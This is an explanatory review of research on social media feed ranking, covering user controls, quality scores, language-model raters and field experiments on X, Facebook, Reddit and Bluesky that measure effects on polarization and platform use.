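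Defaults strongly affect which settings people end up with. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so. When it hid them from the start, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure cleanly measures what people want, because the result depended so heavily on the starting setting. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold with changes such as placing the control on every item.

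Newer buttons follow that advice. Facebook offers "Show More" and "Show Less" on posts, and Meta notes that some people like a post and then ask to see less of its kind, which a count of likes would not reveal. "Show Less" lowers a reel's ranking score only temporarily, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today. In October 2025 Facebook also announced a "Not Interested" button for Reels, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). None of these announcements included results.

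Satisfaction with a control is poor evidence that it works. Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls, which had no effect on the feed, could make users more satisfied, and other research in which people failed to notice large effects from working controls. A platform should therefore test a control by measuring how it changes the feed. Some workshop participants hoped that people would instead tell an AI assistant what they wanted in their own words, but others doubted that users who don't press buttons would type out requests.

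### Quality scores and slow effects

Besides the comment classifiers and measures of audience diversity described earlier, Facebook has based quality scores on paid raters' judgements, fact-checkers' labels, a page's search traffic and a site's position in the web's network of links. Search traffic and links are harder to inflate with posts that merely please Facebook users, but using them puts good new sites, such as a recently launched local news site, at a disadvantage.

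Quality terms can have large effects on what they target. YouTube began demoting "borderline" content in 2019, and says that the time Americans spent watching such videos when they were recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70% that year. It is harder for a company to tell how such terms affect use of the platform, but Cunningham and colleagues report two tests that ran long enough to show this.

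| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months and rose above the holdout |
| Facebook gives some users fewer quality terms | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |

In Facebook's test, most of the effect came from switching off the terms for clickbait and for pages made mainly to show ads. Misleading headlines get clicks immediately, but it may take months of disappointment before readers open the app less often.

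In an invented version of Facebook's test, removing the quality terms raises activity by 0.4% at once but reduces it by 0.05% each month. The gain disappears after eight months, and after two years activity is about 0.8% lower. A two-week launch test would accurately measure the immediate gain of nearly 0.4% but miss the more important long-term loss. Including more users would make the company more certain of the gain without revealing the loss.

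A company that relies only on short tests will tend to reject quality terms whose later gains would make up for their early losses, and to approve changes that slowly tire its users. Longer tests are harder to interpret because the platform changes while they run. Facebook presumably added and altered many quality terms over two years, so the final gap may not be due to the ones it started with. Three months was long enough for YouTube's test and one month was too short for Facebook's, but the published summary doesn't give the size of the later gains and losses, so it is impossible to say how long a test has to be.

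Improving the quality of content doesn't always bring people back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait, spam and scams, from "sensitive" content, which includes nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. Low-quality content typically hurts retention, whereas sensitive content is often engaging and retentive, so a platform that cuts it often loses users. A longer test would therefore support demoting clickbait, but it might only confirm that demoting abuse reduces retention, and the company would then need some other reason to do it.

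### Language models as raters

Workshop participants expected generative AI to produce quality labels faster and more cheaply than paid raters do, but left open how much human involvement it would need.

In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) had a language model score comments from 0 to 10 on criteria from positive psychology, such as whether a comment expresses gratitude or supports good relationships. Participants then chose between comments while seeing only a popularity score resembling likes, only this "expert score", both scores or neither. Those who saw only popularity chose the comment with the higher expert score 50.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% for those who saw both.

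So a visible rating can compete with a visible count of likes. But the experiment measured success by how closely participants agreed with the ratings it had shown them, and some may have followed the number only because it was labelled as expert. The result would probably look similar if the model's ratings were wrong. Wu and Zhao also did not change the order of the comments, so they did not test the score as a term in a value model. A platform that used it that way would influence readers without showing them the rating, so they could not disagree with it.

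### Who decides what is good

Each of these corrections depends on someone's definition of a good post. Facebook asked its raters whether posts "inform, connect, entertain", Wu and Zhao chose positive psychology, and TikTok's list of reasons a video might be inappropriate follows the company's safety rules. A critic could fairly ask why a company's staff should choose that definition for billions of people.

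Stray and colleagues answer that a recommender has to select something, so its designers can't avoid defining what is good by promising only to avoid harm. Ranking by engagement also defines what is good, but less visibly. A platform therefore can't be neutral, but this doesn't show that the company should be the one to choose the definition. Letting each user choose doesn't always help either. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that could infer that a user has an eating disorder should override the user's wish to see dieting videos, and they leave the question open.

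Even when users judge content through surveys, the platform chooses the question. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. According to an internal document from 2020, the question "is meant to support demotion models".

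This may be innocent. Anyone designing a survey checks it against other evidence, and a question about whether posts are good for the world would be a strange one if people gave high marks to hoaxes. But it is misleading for the company to later cite the answers as independent support for its demotions. If staff try twenty questions and keep the one whose answers agree with the misinformation classifier, the agreement results from how they chose the question and is little evidence that users support the demotions. Answers to the other nineteen might have shown that users objected.

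The same suspicion applies to questions that serve the company's commercial aims. Meta's question about returning was the best of those tested at predicting whether users would return, so it would be misleading to present the answers as what users think is good for them. A platform could meet most of this objection by publishing every wording it tried, with the results, and by testing the chosen question against an outcome that was not used to select it. Facebook's dislike model passed roughly this kind of test, because it improved results on surveys it had not been trained on.

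## Field experiments with other rankings

Platforms mostly test their rankings against measures that suit the company. Academics have also run experiments on real feeds, in which they recorded what participants clicked and asked them about their politics, their opponents and their well-being.

### Switching the ranking off, and on

The 2020 project that removed reshares gave other volunteers chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the US election. These volunteers spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram than people with the normal ranking, and saw more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and affective polarization did not measurably change.

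That could mean that ranking has little influence on people's politics, or that its influence outlasts the ranking itself, since the participants had used ranked feeds for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by switching people to a ranked feed as well as away from one. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked For You feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using For You and the rest had chosen the chronological feed.

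| Outcome | Began chronological: stayed | Began chronological: switched | Began on For You: stayed | Began on For You: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

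Switching to For You significantly changed all four outcomes, while switching away from it had no significant effect on any of them. A shortage of participants can't explain that lack of effect, because the group that began on For You was three times as large as the other. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching to For You moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch measurably changed affective polarization, party identification or life satisfaction.

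Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media. People using the For You feed began following conservative activists, and those who later switched to the chronological feed kept seeing posts from those accounts. Switching off a ranking therefore doesn't return people to the feed they would have had without it, which may help explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram.

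The people who began on the chronological feed had rejected X's default, so they may not react to the algorithm as other users would. The experiment also tested X's 2023 system as a whole, so it can't show whether predicted engagement or something else in the ranking favoured conservative posts. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than party identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

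### Moving hostile political posts

A more targeted experiment changes the position of only one kind of post in the ranking. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X during the 2024 US election campaign, using a browser extension that worked without the company's help.

A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. These posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds before the intervention.

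The study lasted ten days, and the researchers left every feed unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 participants, they then pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, and those participants saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. In a parallel experiment, with 529 participants, they inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

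People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Oddly, a 23% increase had as large an effect as a 91% reduction. But both estimates are imprecise, so the true effects could be quite different from each other. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the reduction and 0.2 to 4.8 for the increase.

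Anger and sadness, as reported within the feed, also changed by about 4 or 5 points out of 100. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these effects were probably brief. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the warmer feelings lasted.

Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect on engagement, but their estimates do not rule out a substantial one. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group (16% lower), and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% (38% lower). In the parallel experiment, both rates rose. Chance could produce such differences in samples this small, but a platform could not conclude from these results that demoting hostile posts would not reduce engagement.

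### Five rankings on three platforms

The largest independent test ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. The researchers chose three of these through a competition and added two of their own.

Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts of each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The control group's posts took the same route and came back unchanged, so that everyone's feed loaded equally slowly. The five alternatives were:

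- **Uprank Bridging** ordered posts and comments by Perspective's experimental scores for compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same scores but subtracted points for qualities such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that contradict party stereotypes, such as a Republican defending abortion rights.
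- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model thought both average Republicans and average Democrats would value.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The two Perspective rankings show how much a penalty can matter. The version with penalties used the formula

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

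where "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Suppose the tenants' post about the eviction scores 0.6 for bridging, because it tells a personal story with compassion, but also 0.5 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity. A polite notice about a residents' meeting scores 0.3 for bridging and 0 for the others. Uprank Bridging puts the tenants first, by 0.6 to 0.3. With the penalties, their score falls to 0.15 and the notice ranks above it.

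The next table shows how each alternative compared with normal ranking. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and a negative figure for experience means people reported worse experiences on the platforms. The last three columns show the change in minutes per day. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
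|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

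If all five alternatives truly reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, a test of this size would detect each effect only about a third of the time, so we would expect about one or two significant results. The results are therefore not good grounds for concluding that two of the alternatives reduce polarization and the other three don't.

The pooled reduction is small, equivalent to narrowing the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. That change on its own is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare the reduction to reversing about two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization. Roughly half of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

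Well-being, empathy with the other side, support for political violence and news knowledge did not change significantly, even though Add News was designed to improve knowledge. General trust in other people rose slightly. Of the eight survey measures that Stray and colleagues tabulate, three changed significantly in the pooled results. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.4 significant changes, so the pooled effects are unlikely to be due entirely to chance.

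In the browser, participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. The pooled effects therefore amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. Stray and colleagues argue that the increase on X shows that a platform's own ranking may not be the best available, even for holding people's attention.

However, those pooled figures are almost exactly the same as the figures for the two Perspective rankings alone, while the five separate estimates for X average only 0.13 minutes. The other three alternatives started about a month later, so the pooled calculation may have had no suitable control users for them. The increase of 0.32 minutes on X is therefore best read as a result for the Perspective rankings. Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 17%.

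Diverse Approval is also the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking, and its effect on polarization was the smallest. This is only weak evidence against bridging, because the researchers replaced real approval with a language model's predictions of whether an average Republican and an average Democrat would approve, and they did not systematically check those predictions. Community Notes, by contrast, uses ratings from people who actually disagree.

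The Challenging Stereotypes ranking increased likes, shares and other reactions by about 11% across the three platforms but made people's reported experiences worse. The experience index combines survey answers about whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. A company's decision to launch this ranking would therefore have depended on whether it judged the ranking by reactions or by the survey.

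### Limiting the loudest users

Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed, so researchers can write the whole ranking themselves. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, built three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of very frequent posters and of toxic posts. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to the feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

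The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the nearly 80% figure may describe outrage alone. Almost a quarter of all Bluesky posts used political language. If the chronological feed matched that proportion, a 57% increase would make the engagement feed about 39% political.

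People with the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They misjudged how acceptable other people found toxic posts, but the two accounts differ on the direction. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated others' tolerance of toxicity, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting to it. Northwestern University quotes Brady as describing the opposite error, but also calls the result unexpected. That fits Kellogg Insight's version better, because the researchers had feared that seeing more toxic posts would make such posts seem normal.

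The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study reacted to toxic or highly emotional posts, so the reactions that spread such posts probably come from a few heavy users.

The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. But participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so the study can't show which feed they would have returned to by choice.

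Kellogg Insight says this feed made no judgements about content and gave users a more equal voice. Northwestern University, however, says the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. In the study's peer review file, a referee of the original plan likened finding fewer toxic posts to checking that the algorithm worked. That objection applies less to the engagement feed, because nobody designed it to favour outrage.

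Another referee warned that the planned sample of 1,600 was too small to detect attitude changes of the size usual in this field. The final sample of 2,000 was only slightly larger, so finding no change in people's own attitudes would be weak evidence that they stayed the same.

### Comparing the effects

| Experiment | Participants and length | Change in ranking | Feelings about the parties | Use of the platform |
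|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Tens of thousands, three months | Ranked to chronological | No measurable change | Time down about 20% and 10% |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 1,206 people, seven weeks | Chronological to For You | No measurable change | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 3,759 people, seven weeks | For You to chronological | No measurable change | Engagement down 0.06 (not significant) |
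| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 727 people, ten days | 91% fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 529 people, ten days | 23% more hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | 9,386 people, six months | Five alternatives, pooled | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Down 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, up 11% on X |
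| Brady and colleagues, Bluesky | 2,000 people, eight weeks | Engagement compared with chronological | Other people seemed more hostile | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |

The figures in degrees are not directly comparable, because Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap in warmth between the two parties. If about half of the 1.5-degree change Stray and colleagues found came from feelings about the other party, the comparable figure is around 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect Piccardi and colleagues found.

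The studies that found an effect on polarization and those that found none may also have closer results than their conclusions suggest. Removing reshares in 2020 changed affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers reported no detectable effect. Stray and colleagues reported a significant reduction of 0.027 standard deviations. A true effect of that size could easily produce a null result in one study and a significant one in another.

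Changing the ranking affected what people saw far more than what they thought. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts from people's feeds and moved their feelings by 2 points out of 100. Perceptions of other people changed on Bluesky, and momentary anger changed on X. Party identification and well-being stayed about the same wherever researchers measured them. The clearest exception to this pattern is that people who switched to X's algorithm shifted their opinions on current issues.

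Beliefs may be easier to change in a controlled setting. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen varied how a system selected and ranked posts in a two-wave experiment with 1,500 people. Ranking by approval across different groups helped people reach consensus, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026). Ranking that the researchers call intelligence-based made both individual and collective judgements more accurate.

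Because a group can agree on something false, a ranking that improves either agreement or accuracy may not improve the other. An earlier version of the paper by Burton and colleagues reported only partial support for its hypotheses. The participants were also not using their everyday feeds, where a few reranked posts compete with the influence of friends, television and long-held opinions.

### Why the results differ

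The experiments started from different kinds of engagement ranking and replaced them with different alternatives. On Facebook, switching to a chronological feed removed much of the effect of the ranking's quality terms, and the feed contained more untrustworthy material. On Bluesky, researchers filtered spam, bots and hate speech out of the posts they collected, then compared a chronological feed with an engagement ranking they had built themselves. The chronological feed contained less outrage. The Bluesky comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of predicted engagement, but it is weaker evidence about the feeds that large platforms run.

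The amount of exposure also differed. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people whose feeds contained political posts and told them to use X only in the browser. Stray and colleagues accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer, and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones. If someone did half of her scrolling on a phone and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, a 1.5-degree change would become 3 degrees with the new ranking on both devices. The effect may not be proportional, and none of the experiments tested whether it is.

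Longer experiments did not produce larger effects. The biggest shift in feelings came after a week of altered feeds, while three months of a chronological feed produced no measurable shift. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, before any effect of recent posts had time to fade. A six-month experiment is a better test of whether an effect lasts, but people drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 completed the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between rankings, but those who stayed may still be unusually patient or interested in research.

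As in the reshare experiment, participants' friends mostly kept their usual feeds. If a whole network switched feeds, people who saw fewer insults might write fewer, and their friends would see fewer still. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the effects larger on a real platform. They also expect politicians and journalists to write more constructively once the ranking rewards it.

Publishers might instead learn to imitate the qualities that score well. Jigsaw's classifiers for compassion and personal stories rate the text of a post, not its author's intentions. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly picked out long comments. Publishers don't adapt to a small test, but after a full launch a party's social media team might begin its attacks on opponents with touching stories about voters.
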